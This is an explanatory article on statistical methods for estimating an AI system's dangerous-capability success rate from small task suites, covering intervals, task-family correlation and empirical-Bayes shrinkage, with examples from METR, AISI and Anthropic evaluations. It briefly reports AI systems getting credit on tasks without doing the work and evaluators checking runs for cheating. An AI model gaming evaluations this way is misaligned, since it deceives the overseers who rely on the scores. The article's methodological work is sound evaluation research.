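# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities from small task sets with hierarchical models

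## What is being estimated, and why there are so few tasks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or running AI research unaided. The evaluator gives the system a set of problems, or tasks, lets it make one or more attempts (runs) at each, and counts the successes. "System" means the AI together with its tools and settings, because changing the tools can change the score. Developers run these tests before a release, and so do outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit that specialises in such work.

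The results inform decisions about AI systems. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a capability threshold as an ability that points to a potentially severe risk, that a test can detect, and that should trigger some action once a system has it. AISI hoped eventually to specify in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, has two tiers of cyber risk. A system in the lower tier gives real technical help with known methods of attack, while one in the upper tier carries out whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, judged that it was getting closer to the upper, and gave the general public a version with extra filters against offensive use.

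Such verdicts can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 systems was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Score, success rate and harm

Anthropic reports that on a test called ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 built a complete exploit (a program that turns a security flaw into control of the machine) in 222 of 410 runs. This score describes 41 particular flaws, all already patched and all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To make decisions about the system, a developer wants to know its success rate, meaning the share of all tasks of the relevant kind that it would solve. The score is only an estimate of that rate. The test was prompted by the broader question of how much harm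 someone could do with the system, or the system could do by itself.

An evaluator can use statistics to estimate a success rate from a score, but only after someone has specified which kind of task the rate covers. The 41 flaws could be treated as a sample of flaws in V8, in browsers, or in software generally. The calculation is the same in each case, but the estimate becomes less believable as the category widens, because nobody drew the 41 flaws at random from all software.

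A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it solves with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's suite of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228. The estimate rose by 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither system had changed. METR attributed such shifts mostly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it concluded that evaluators need to define the distribution of tasks on which they are measuring performance.

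Inferring harm from a success rate is a separate problem that more tasks do not solve. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls an ability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It reports that non-experts with an AI system had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI systems from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but anyone who had read the protocol result as a measure of danger would have expected a large one.

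In a cyber test built on the Firefox browser, Anthropic counted working exploits in 245 of 250 runs, but the target was a stripped-down engine without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. The 98% rate therefore does not measure how often the system could take over a real person's browser. Evaluators accept such proxies because, as AISI points out, testing the actual harm would be dangerous.

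### Why the suites are small

Task counts from 2026 vary a good deal. Those below come from Anthropic, except for the time-horizon suite, whose count METR gave in January.

| Test | Tasks | What one task is |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | 2 | Designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen |
| DNA synthesis screening | 10 | Designing fragments of one pathogen that slip past a supplier's checks |
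| ExploitBench | 41 | Building an exploit for one flaw in V8 |
| Firefox 147 | 50 | Building an exploit from one category of crash |
| Time-horizon suite | 228 | A software, machine-learning or cybersecurity job |
| OSS-Fuzz | about 830 | Finding and exploiting a flaw from one entry point in open-source software |
| ExploitGym | 869 | Turning one known flaw into unauthorised code execution |

The two largest suites draw on existing collections of bugs in real software. Even there, the task count overstates the amount of independent evidence. The 830 or so entry points in OSS-Fuzz belong to only 228 projects, and results on two entry points in the same project may well be correlated. By contrast, there are only two virology tasks. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. It is very hard to tell from two tasks how the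 model would have scored on a third.

When there are no ready-made problems to use, experts have to write each task. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is a collection that supplies many of METR's tasks), a co-author of METR's original time-horizon paper wrote, "We basically made the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars." Some tasks also turn out to be flawed. In its revision, METR dropped 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could get credit without doing the work. METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

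Someone must then measure how hard the tasks are for people. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to complete them while being timed. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The author who commented on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* put the cost of this timing at over $150,000. Very long tasks are the scarcest, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expects to take a person eight hours or more.

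Runs also cost money, and the amount depends on their length. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or under $2 a run. PaperBench, in which a system tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for a single pass, or $475 a paper, and eight passes would cost more than $75,000. AISI's *HiBayES* puts the cost of one task in complex settings at hundreds of dollars, and gives this as the reason evaluators have to work with small datasets.

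Time is also short. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and needs at least one to two weeks for restarts, repairs and checks for cheating. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR used three tasks and benchmarks of its own choosing and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic and earlier work, including the system's scores on 212 benchmarks.

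Running a system again on the same tasks is a poor substitute for testing it on more tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a system always solves a task, repeat runs do little more than confirm the first result.

Secrecy makes the shortage of tasks worse. If a task's solution is public, it may end up in an AI's training data, and the AI can then succeed from memory rather than skill. Evaluators therefore keep their tasks private and can seldom use each other's. Developers withhold other evidence for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of its most informative evidence because Anthropic redacted whatever it thought could speed up other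 developers.

### An invented suite of 24 tasks

Each later step of the method uses the same example, a cybersecurity suite of 24 tasks with invented figures. A new system attempts each task once and solves 12. Earlier systems average 30% on tasks of this kind, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer's threshold is a success rate of 50%. The example is easier than a real evaluation, where the evaluator would have to estimate the spread among earlier systems.

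A score of 12 out of 24 is exactly on the threshold. It could come from a system that would solve half of all such tasks, or from one that is only a little better than its predecessors and happened to be tested on tasks that suited it.

Write θ for the *success rate*, n for the number of tasks and x for the number solved. The obvious estimate of θ is the observed share:

θ̂ = x / n = 12 / 24 = 0.50

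Had the experts written 24 other tasks of the same kind, the share would probably have come out differently. The *sampling variance* measures how much it would move from one such set to the next. If the tasks are independent random draws, with one run at each, then

sampling variance = θ(1 − θ) / n

The standard error is the square root of the sampling variance, so it is in the same units as the success rate. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the variance is 0.0025 and the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. For PaperBench, that would mean 80 papers instead of 20 and $38,000 instead of $9,500, not including the cost of preparing the new papers. The *between-system variance* measures how much true success rates differ between systems. In the example it is 0.10² = 0.01, and adding tasks would not reduce it.

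Percentages are awkward to adjust near their ends, since a rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%. Statisticians therefore often switch to the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

log-odds = ln( θ / (1 − θ) )

A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 30% becomes −0.85. This scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 94% to 99% adds 1.84. That seems right, because a system that moves from 94% to 99% has cut its failures from six in a hundred to one.

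An evaluator who knows the earlier systems has some expectation of the new one before seeing any results: somewhere around 30%, most likely between 20% and 40%. Written out as a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, this expectation is the *prior*. The *posterior* is the distribution once the evaluator has taken the results into account, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

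Here p(θ) is the prior, p(x | θ) is the chance of solving exactly x tasks if the success rate is θ, and p(θ | x) is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two terms on the right for every value of θ, then rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior. Most of the posterior probability goes to values of θ that were plausible under the prior and that make 12 successes out of 24 relatively likely.

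An evaluator could ignore the earlier systems and report 50%, or ignore the 24 tasks and report 30%. *Partial pooling* is the course between: one estimates the systems together, so that each estimate draws on the others. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = w × θ̂ + (1 − w) × μ

where μ is the group's average, 0.30 in the example, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises with the number of tasks and falls the more closely the systems resemble one another. Systems are only one possible group. As AISI notes, evaluation data usually come in nested layers, with repeated runs inside tasks, tasks inside subdomains and domains, and often several systems on the same tasks. An evaluator can pool at any of these layers.

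Pooling needs a reason to think that the new system belongs with the old ones. The usual form of that reason is *exchangeability*, the assumption that, before seeing the results, nothing known marks out one member of the group from the others. For two systems this means that swapping them leaves the probabilities as they were,

p(θ₁ = a, θ₂ = b) = p(θ₁ = b, θ₂ = a)

for any rates a and b, and the same goes for any number of systems in any order. The systems need not be equally good. But somebody who had to bet beforehand on which was the best would have no grounds for choosing one over another. If the new system came out a year after the rest and took ten times the computing power to train, that somebody would have very good grounds, and the 30% average would be a doubtful guide to it.

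## First step: what the tasks show without borrowing

An evaluator should first make an estimate from the 24 tasks alone, before adding data from earlier systems. Comparing it with the pooled estimates shows how much the earlier data changed the result. If an evaluator publishes only the pooled estimate, readers cannot tell how much of it depends on the earlier systems.

The unpooled estimate is simply the observed share of 50%, and most of the work goes into the interval around it.

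### Three intervals for 12 out of 24

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows roughly a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( θ̂(1 − θ̂) / n )

Here the standard error is 10.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 30% to 70%. The label "95%" means that about 95 in 100 intervals made this way should contain the true success rate. The proportion that actually do is the method's *coverage*.

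The formula has a weak point, which is that it computes the standard error from the observed share θ̂ when it ought to use the true rate θ. Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this. It consists of every value of θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from θ itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[ θ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

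For 12 tasks solved out of 24, the interval is 31.4% to 68.6%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains its midpoint as the share of tasks solved after adding about four imaginary tasks, half of them counted as solved. Here the extra tasks leave the midpoint at 50%, but they would pull a very high or very low score towards it.

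The third interval comes from Bayes' theorem. The evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After x successes in n tasks, the posterior is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

θ | x ~ Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1)

In the example, the posterior is Beta(13, 13), and its middle 95% runs from 31.3% to 68.7%. This range is almost the same as Wilson's interval, but it means that, given the prior, the success rate has a 95% probability of lying within it. The posterior also gives the probability that the success rate is above the developer's threshold of 50%. That probability is exactly one half with 12 successes and would have been 89% with 15.

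### No successes at all

Suppose the system had failed all 24 tasks. The observed success rate and its estimated standard error would both be zero, so the usual confidence interval would have no width. Read literally, that interval would mean the system could never solve a task of this kind, even though a system that solves one such task in ten has an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) of failing all 24.

An exact limit is easy to find in this case. The chance of no successes is (1 − θ)²⁴, so one looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

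(1 − θ)²⁴ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 11.7%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing only failures would be less than 5%. The quick approximation 3/n gives 12.5%. A uniform prior gives a similar result, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 11.3%.

Whether such a result is reassuring depends on what success rate would be dangerous. If the threshold is 50%, 24 failures leave little doubt that the rate on tasks of this kind is below it. If one success in a hundred attempts would be dangerous, 24 failures are far too few, because it takes 299 failures without a success to bring the limit below 1%. Anthropic's DNA-screening test has ten tasks, and failing all ten would leave a limit of 26%.

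The usual interval also shrinks to zero width when a system solves every task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson's interval for that reason. The usual interval can also include impossible success rates when a score is close to either end. With one, two or three successes out of 24, for example, it extends below zero.

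### How often the intervals are right

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true success rate, so researchers simulate evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the process with five random seeds.

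At 100 tasks, the usual intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That share was lower for smaller sets and for the bootstrap, a popular alternative that randomly resamples the observed results and recomputes the score each time. Wilson's interval and the Beta posterior contained the true rate about as often as labelled at every size. The two-sided exact interval was too wide. For example, it gives 29% to 71% for 12 out of 24.

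The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates, including the middling ones where the usual interval does well, so it can hide larger shortfalls near 0 and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used a harsher test to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free package that analyses AI evaluations. Seven of the simulation's twelve true success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The table gives the coverage of intervals labelled 95%. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Beta posterior whose prior puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 100% than a uniform prior does.

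| Tasks | Usual interval | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The poor figures for the usual interval come largely from the zero-width problem. At a true rate of 2%, a system fails all 24 tasks 62% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero. The harsher simulation is probably the better guide for dangerous-capability tests, because their scores are often near one end: a system either cannot do the job yet or does it nearly every time. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the usual interval did better, with 84.9% coverage at 15 tasks and 90.7% at 30.

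The two papers recommend different replacements. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the Beta posterior for a single score, and Bayesian methods for most harder problems. Arawjo prefers frequentist methods, which treat the success rate as a fixed number and judge an interval by how often it would contain that number over repeated samples. The Jeffreys interval scored slightly better than Wilson's on a combined measure of width and accuracy (0.239 against 0.244, where lower is better), but Arawjo chose Wilson's for consistency with the rest of the evalstats package. The package does use a Bayesian method for differences between ratings on a five-point scale.

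Researchers disagree more substantially about how to compare two systems on the same tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two sets of results. Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the usual formula, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method (91.7% against 89.0%). It also produced fewer false differences (1.2% against 2.3%) but detected somewhat fewer real ones.

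For a single score like 12 out of 24, the choice between Wilson and Beta hardly matters. The Beta posterior is more convenient for anyone who plans to pool later, because pooling only requires a different prior. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars. They warn that a more specific prior gives tighter intervals but can introduce bias if the information behind it is unreliable. In their simulations, the uniform prior made the intervals for small sets too wide when the true rates were close together.

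evalstats prints no statistics at all below 15 tasks. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues got good coverage from Wilson's interval with as few as three tasks. An interval from three tasks is valid but very wide, and an evaluator can report it as long as nobody mistakes it for precision.

### Tasks of one family

All these intervals assume the tasks are independent draws. Suppose the 24 tasks form six families of four, and the tasks in each family involve the same kind of memory error. A system that can solve one task in a family will probably solve the others, so the fourth result adds less information than the first.

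The *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish devised for household surveys, measures the loss. A solved task scores 1 and a failed task scores 0, so each result has variance θ(1 − θ). Let m be the number of tasks in a family and ρ the correlation between two results from the same family. Those two results then have covariance ρθ(1 − θ). We assume that results from different families are uncorrelated.

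The variance of an average of n results is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. Each task has m − 1 siblings, which makes n(m − 1) covariances. Therefore

Var(θ̂) = [ nθ(1 − θ) + n(m − 1)ρθ(1 − θ) ] / n² = θ(1 − θ)/n × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The last bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the *effective* number, meaning how many independent tasks would have been equally informative. With four tasks to a family and ρ = 0.3,

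design effect = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and effective number = 24 / 1.9 = 12.6

Using 12.6 instead of 24 in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 31–69% to 26–74%. The exact upper limit on the success rate after 24 failures rises from 11.7% to 21%. If the tasks in each family always succeeded or failed together (ρ = 1), only six results would be independent and the limit would be 39%.

The trouble is that somebody has to supply ρ. Suppose the families' scores were 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 out of four. The standard estimate compares the variation between families with the variation inside them:

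ρ̂ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where B is m times the variance of the family scores, here 0.50, and W is the average variance inside a family, here 0.194. This gives ρ̂ = 0.28. But a rough 95% interval for ρ goes from zero to about 0.8, so the 24 tasks could be worth anything from 7 independent ones to the full 24. After 24 failures the results contain no variation, and nobody could estimate ρ from them at all.

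Anglin uses a second correction to account for the small number of families. It multiplies the effective number by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are families. For six families, t is 2.57, so the effective number falls from 12.6 to 7.3 and the interval becomes 21–79%. Anglin's simulations concerned text classification, with about 30 texts from each person and ρ near 0.1. With 20 people, an interval closely related to Wilson's had 93.0% coverage with the first correction alone and 94.7% with both.

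Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped tasks. In small sets, neither the usual interval nor one with standard errors adjusted for the grouping had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size. The test favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that it fitted. However, the method still did well when the researchers changed the distribution of true rates. Such a model can include separate effects for task families and whole domains, whereas the design effect needs only one extra number.

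### Repeated runs

If we treat each task as a family and its runs as members, the same formula shows how little an evaluator gains by running the system several times on each task. Here ρ is the share of total variance that lies between tasks.

The split that METR found for GPT-5 on mid-length tasks (a third always solved, a third never, a third sometimes) gives a rough idea of the size of ρ. If the mixed tasks have a 50% chance of success, ρ is two thirds. Six runs on each of 24 tasks make 144 results, and

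144 / (1 + 5 × 2/3) = 33

The 144 runs therefore give about as much information as one run on each of 33 tasks. Even unlimited runs on the same 24 tasks would not raise that number above 36, because they would measure the system's success rate only on those tasks.

The correction widens the interval around Anthropic's published ExploitBench score of 222 successes in 410 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 49% to 59%. With ten runs per flaw and the same ρ of two thirds, the interval is 42% to 66%.

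In some statistical methods for evaluations, the uncertainty does shrink steadily as runs accumulate. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) estimates a system's average success probability on a fixed set of questions, such as those of one mathematics competition. For 12 successes in 24 single runs, its formula gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points, less than half the 10.2 calculated above, and this figure approaches zero as more runs are added. The smaller figure is reasonable for ranking systems on one competition, but it is far too optimistic for an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, who wants to know about tasks that are not in the set.

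### Planning by the number of sources

An evaluator who knows ρ in advance can decide how many families to include before paying for any tasks. Qiu (2026) tested how well such planning works in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, where a source is whatever the related tasks have in common. One of Qiu's two main benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which uses each template for a school mathematics problem to generate many versions with different details.

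Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and varied the number of templates. With 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

To test whether a pilot could have predicted this, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from 15 of the original questions behind the templates and made predictions for the rest. The design effect implied that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. They differed because the comparison sample of 100 templates took up much of the available pool, and such a sample varies less than one drawn from an unlimited pool. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was 3.49 against a measured 3.52. For dangerous capabilities, the pool is every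 task of the relevant kind, which is practically unlimited, so the simple formula without the correction is the right one. Qiu also used it to widen intervals after the fact, which raised their coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%.

The other main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories. Its ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu used the published results of ten other AI systems instead of running a pilot. For a typical new system, the predictions were within 3% whenever the tasks came from two or more repositories. Predictions based on only three earlier systems were nearly as accurate.

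This is already a mild form of borrowing, because the earlier systems affect the width of the interval, though not the estimate of 50%. There may be no good way to avoid borrowing when the sources are few. Qiu also tried resampling whole repositories from the evaluated tasks, which needs no outside data, but the coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one.

The borrowed ρ may not fit a new system, because it varied between systems on SWE-bench, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. It also depends on the mix of tasks. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the typical value fell from 0.034 to 0.012, which suggests that evaluators can remove much of the problem by fixing the proportions of easy and hard tasks beforehand. The correction failed for a score that counts a task as solved if any of 16 runs succeeds, with coverage of only 76% to 85% on the most concentrated samples. The correction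 is therefore unreliable when evaluators give a system many attempts to see its best performance.

The table below shows how the effective number of tasks in a 24-task suite depends on how the tasks are grouped. Its outer columns use values of ρ close to those Qiu found for repositories and templates.

| Grouping | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 families of 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
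| 12 families of 2 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| 6 families of 4 | 21.4 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| 3 families of 8 | 18.8 | 7.7 | 3.9 |

Adding tasks to existing families soon stops helping. At a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.3, six families provide no more information than 20 independent tasks, however many tasks each family contains.

Starting a new family usually takes more work than adding a task to an existing one, because an expert has to think of a different problem. Suppose the first task in a family takes twice as much work as each further one. The work needed for the six families of four could then produce either 15 unrelated tasks or ten pairs. The six families are worth 12.6 unrelated tasks, while the ten pairs are worth 15.4. The pairs also let the evaluator estimate ρ, which isn't possible with 15 unrelated tasks.

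## Second step: empirical-Bayes shrinkage towards the group

Qiu used earlier systems only to set the width of an interval. An evaluator can also use them to adjust the estimate itself, by pulling the new system's score towards the group's average. Two variances determine how strong the pull should be.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose the true success rates of the systems in the group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and between-system variance A. Suppose also that a system's observed share θ̂ varies normally around its true rate θ, with sampling variance σ²:

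θ ~ N(μ, A)

θ̂ | θ ~ N(θ, σ²)

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two curves:

p(θ | θ̂) ∝ exp[ −(θ̂ − θ)² / (2σ²) ] × exp[ −(θ − μ)² / (2A) ]

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain θ gives the exponent

−½ [ (1/σ² + 1/A) θ² − 2 (θ̂/σ² + μ/A) θ ]

A normal curve with mean m and variance v has the exponent −½ [ θ²/v − 2mθ/v ], apart from a constant. The posterior is therefore normal too, and matching the terms gives

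1/v = 1/σ² + 1/A and m = v (θ̂/σ² + μ/A)

which simplifies to

m = wθ̂ + (1 − w)μ and v = wσ², where w = A / (A + σ²)

This is the pooled estimate introduced earlier, now with a formula for its weight.

In the example, A is 0.01. The sampling variance depends on the unknown true rate, but at a rate of 40% it is 0.4 × 0.6 / 24 = 0.01, and at 50% it would be nearly the same. So w is one half, and

pooled estimate = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40

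posterior variance = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, standard deviation = 0.071

95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.071 = 0.26 to 0.54

The interval is now 28 percentage points wide instead of 40. The probability that the system is above the 50% threshold has dropped from 50% to 8%, although the test results are the same. Shrinking towards the group's average has the same effect here as adding 24 tasks of which the system solved 30%, which gives an estimate of (12 + 7.2) / 48 = 0.40. Any objection to adding 24 imaginary results to the data therefore applies equally to this prior.

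With a larger suite the same prior matters less. The table assumes a score of 50% each time.

| Tasks | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 34% | 16–52% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 37% | 21–53% |
| 24 | 0.50 | 40% | 26–54% |
| 48 | 0.67 | 43% | 32–55% |
| 96 | 0.80 | 46% | 37–55% |

The two normal curves are approximations. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods for economists, shows that the pooled estimate has the lowest expected squared error of any linear function of the score even when neither curve is normal, provided the means and variances are right. This result does not cover the interval, but one can check the interval with a Beta(6, 14) prior, which has the same mean and variance. After 12 successes in 24 tasks, the posterior is Beta(18, 26), with a mean of 41% and an interval of 27% to 56%. The estimate barely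 changes, but the probability of being above the threshold is 11% instead of 8%. The Beta version is safer for a decision that depends on that probability.

So far μ and A have been known, which makes this ordinary Bayesian estimation. It becomes *empirical Bayes* when the evaluator estimates them from the group's scores.

### Getting the sampling variance right

A mistake in σ² now shifts the estimate as well as the interval. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the sampling variance of an AI agent's score into two parts. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator makes r runs at each of n tasks, then

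σ² = [ variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / r ] / n

Running each task more times reduces only the second part. In METR's three-way split of tasks for GPT-5, used earlier, the variance across tasks is 0.167 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.083. Six runs on each of 24 tasks then give σ² = 0.0075, and a score of 50% shrinks to 41%. An evaluator who mistook the 144 runs for 144 independent tasks would use σ² = 0.0017, give the score a weight of 0.85 and report 47%.

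Related tasks have the opposite effect. If the 24 tasks carry only as much information as 12.6 independent ones, as in the six families of four, σ² rises to 0.019. The weight then falls to 0.34 and the estimate falls to 37%, with an interval of 21% to 53%.

When a system fails every task, its estimated sampling variance is zero, so the formula puts all the weight on its own score and does no pooling, even though the suite gives very little information in this case. Survey statisticians know this problem from small area estimation, where they might estimate a district's poverty rate from a handful of interviews. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (Rao and Rao, 2026) reports that practitioners smooth the estimated sampling variances before using them. A simple way to do this is to compute σ² at the group's average. With μ = 0.30, σ² is 0.00875, and a system that fails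 all 24 tasks gets an estimate of 14% instead of zero.

### What James and Stein proved

Shrinkage also has a justification that does not treat the systems as draws from any distribution. In 1961 James and Stein considered several unknown means, fixed at any values whatever, each with one normal observation of the same known variance. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give a version that shrinks towards the observed average. For k systems with average score θ̄, it is

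estimate for system i = θ̄ + [ 1 − (k − 3)σ² / V ] × (θ̂ᵢ − θ̄)

where V is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from θ̄. With four or more systems, the expected total squared error of these estimates is lower than that of the plain scores, whatever the true rates are.

The result is surprising because each plain score is a good estimate of its own system's rate, but the spread of the scores explains it. Luck adds to the real differences between systems, so observed scores are on average more spread out than true rates, with variance A + σ² instead of A. The highest scores tend to belong to systems that were lucky as well as good. We can't tell how much luck contributed from a single score, but we can estimate its typical contribution from the spread of several. The square bracket in the formula estimates the weight w from that spread.

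How much this saves depends on the size of the group. When A = σ², as in the example, the expected squared error per system falls by

½ × (k − 3) / k

That is 12.5% with four systems, 31% with eight and 42% with 18. The limit is 50%, which an evaluator who knew μ and A would get with any number of systems.

These savings are totals over the group, and shrinkage can make the estimate for a single member worse. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage improves a member's estimate only if its true value lies within √(2 + σ²/A) between-member standard deviations of the mean. In the example, this is √3 = 1.73 standard deviations, or 17.3 percentage points, so shrinkage improves the estimates for systems with true rates between about 13% and 47% and worsens the rest.

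The plain score is thus more accurate on average for every system that has really crossed the 50% threshold. If the true rate is 60%, the shrunken estimate will average 45%, with a typical error of 16 points, against 10 for the plain score. Shrinkage still reduces the total error because such systems are rare if the prior is right (about one in 12 lies outside the range on either side), but they are the systems a safety evaluation is meant to find.

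Hull and Kolesár add that a researcher who cares about only one member of the group does not need these tools. This applies to an evaluator of one new system, who cannot rely on James and Stein's guarantee because it covers the group as a whole. The case for reporting 40% therefore has to be Bayesian, and it holds only if the exchangeability assumption does.

Shrunken estimates are also unsuitable for describing a whole group, because they vary too little. In the example, true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, observed scores 14 and shrunken estimates only 7. The true share of such systems above 50% is 2.3%, but counting observed scores would give about 8%, and counting shrunken estimates 0.2%. The right way to find the share is to estimate μ and A and compute it from those.

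### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested whether the theorem was useful in practice. They took the batting averages of 18 professional baseball players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is a success rate, the share of attempts that end in a hit, and 45 attempts is about the size of a dangerous-capability suite. They treated each player's average over the rest of the season, usually several hundred attempts, as his true rate.

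Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, an exceptionally good hitter, to see how the method would treat an extreme case. The other 17 were the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 attempts in either of two weekly tables. They first transformed the averages to a scale on which the sampling variance is close to 1 for every player, then applied the formula. The players' early averages varied hardly more than they would have by luck alone, so the weight on a player's own record was only 0.21.

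The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the plain averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Remainder of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Ron Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.230 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |

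Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. His early average was 54 thousandths too high, and the shrunken estimate was 56 thousandths too low. This change in the direction of the error is harmless for a batting average, but in a capability evaluation an overestimate may lead to unnecessary precautions and an underestimate to too few.

Clemente had hit well for years, so anyone who followed baseball could have predicted the problem. He was not exchangeable with the other players, but the formula could not use that knowledge. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move from the player's own record. A mild limit raised Clemente's estimate to 0.334 and cut the total error further. A stricter limit raised it to 0.351, very close to his true average, but lost some of the group's gain in accuracy.

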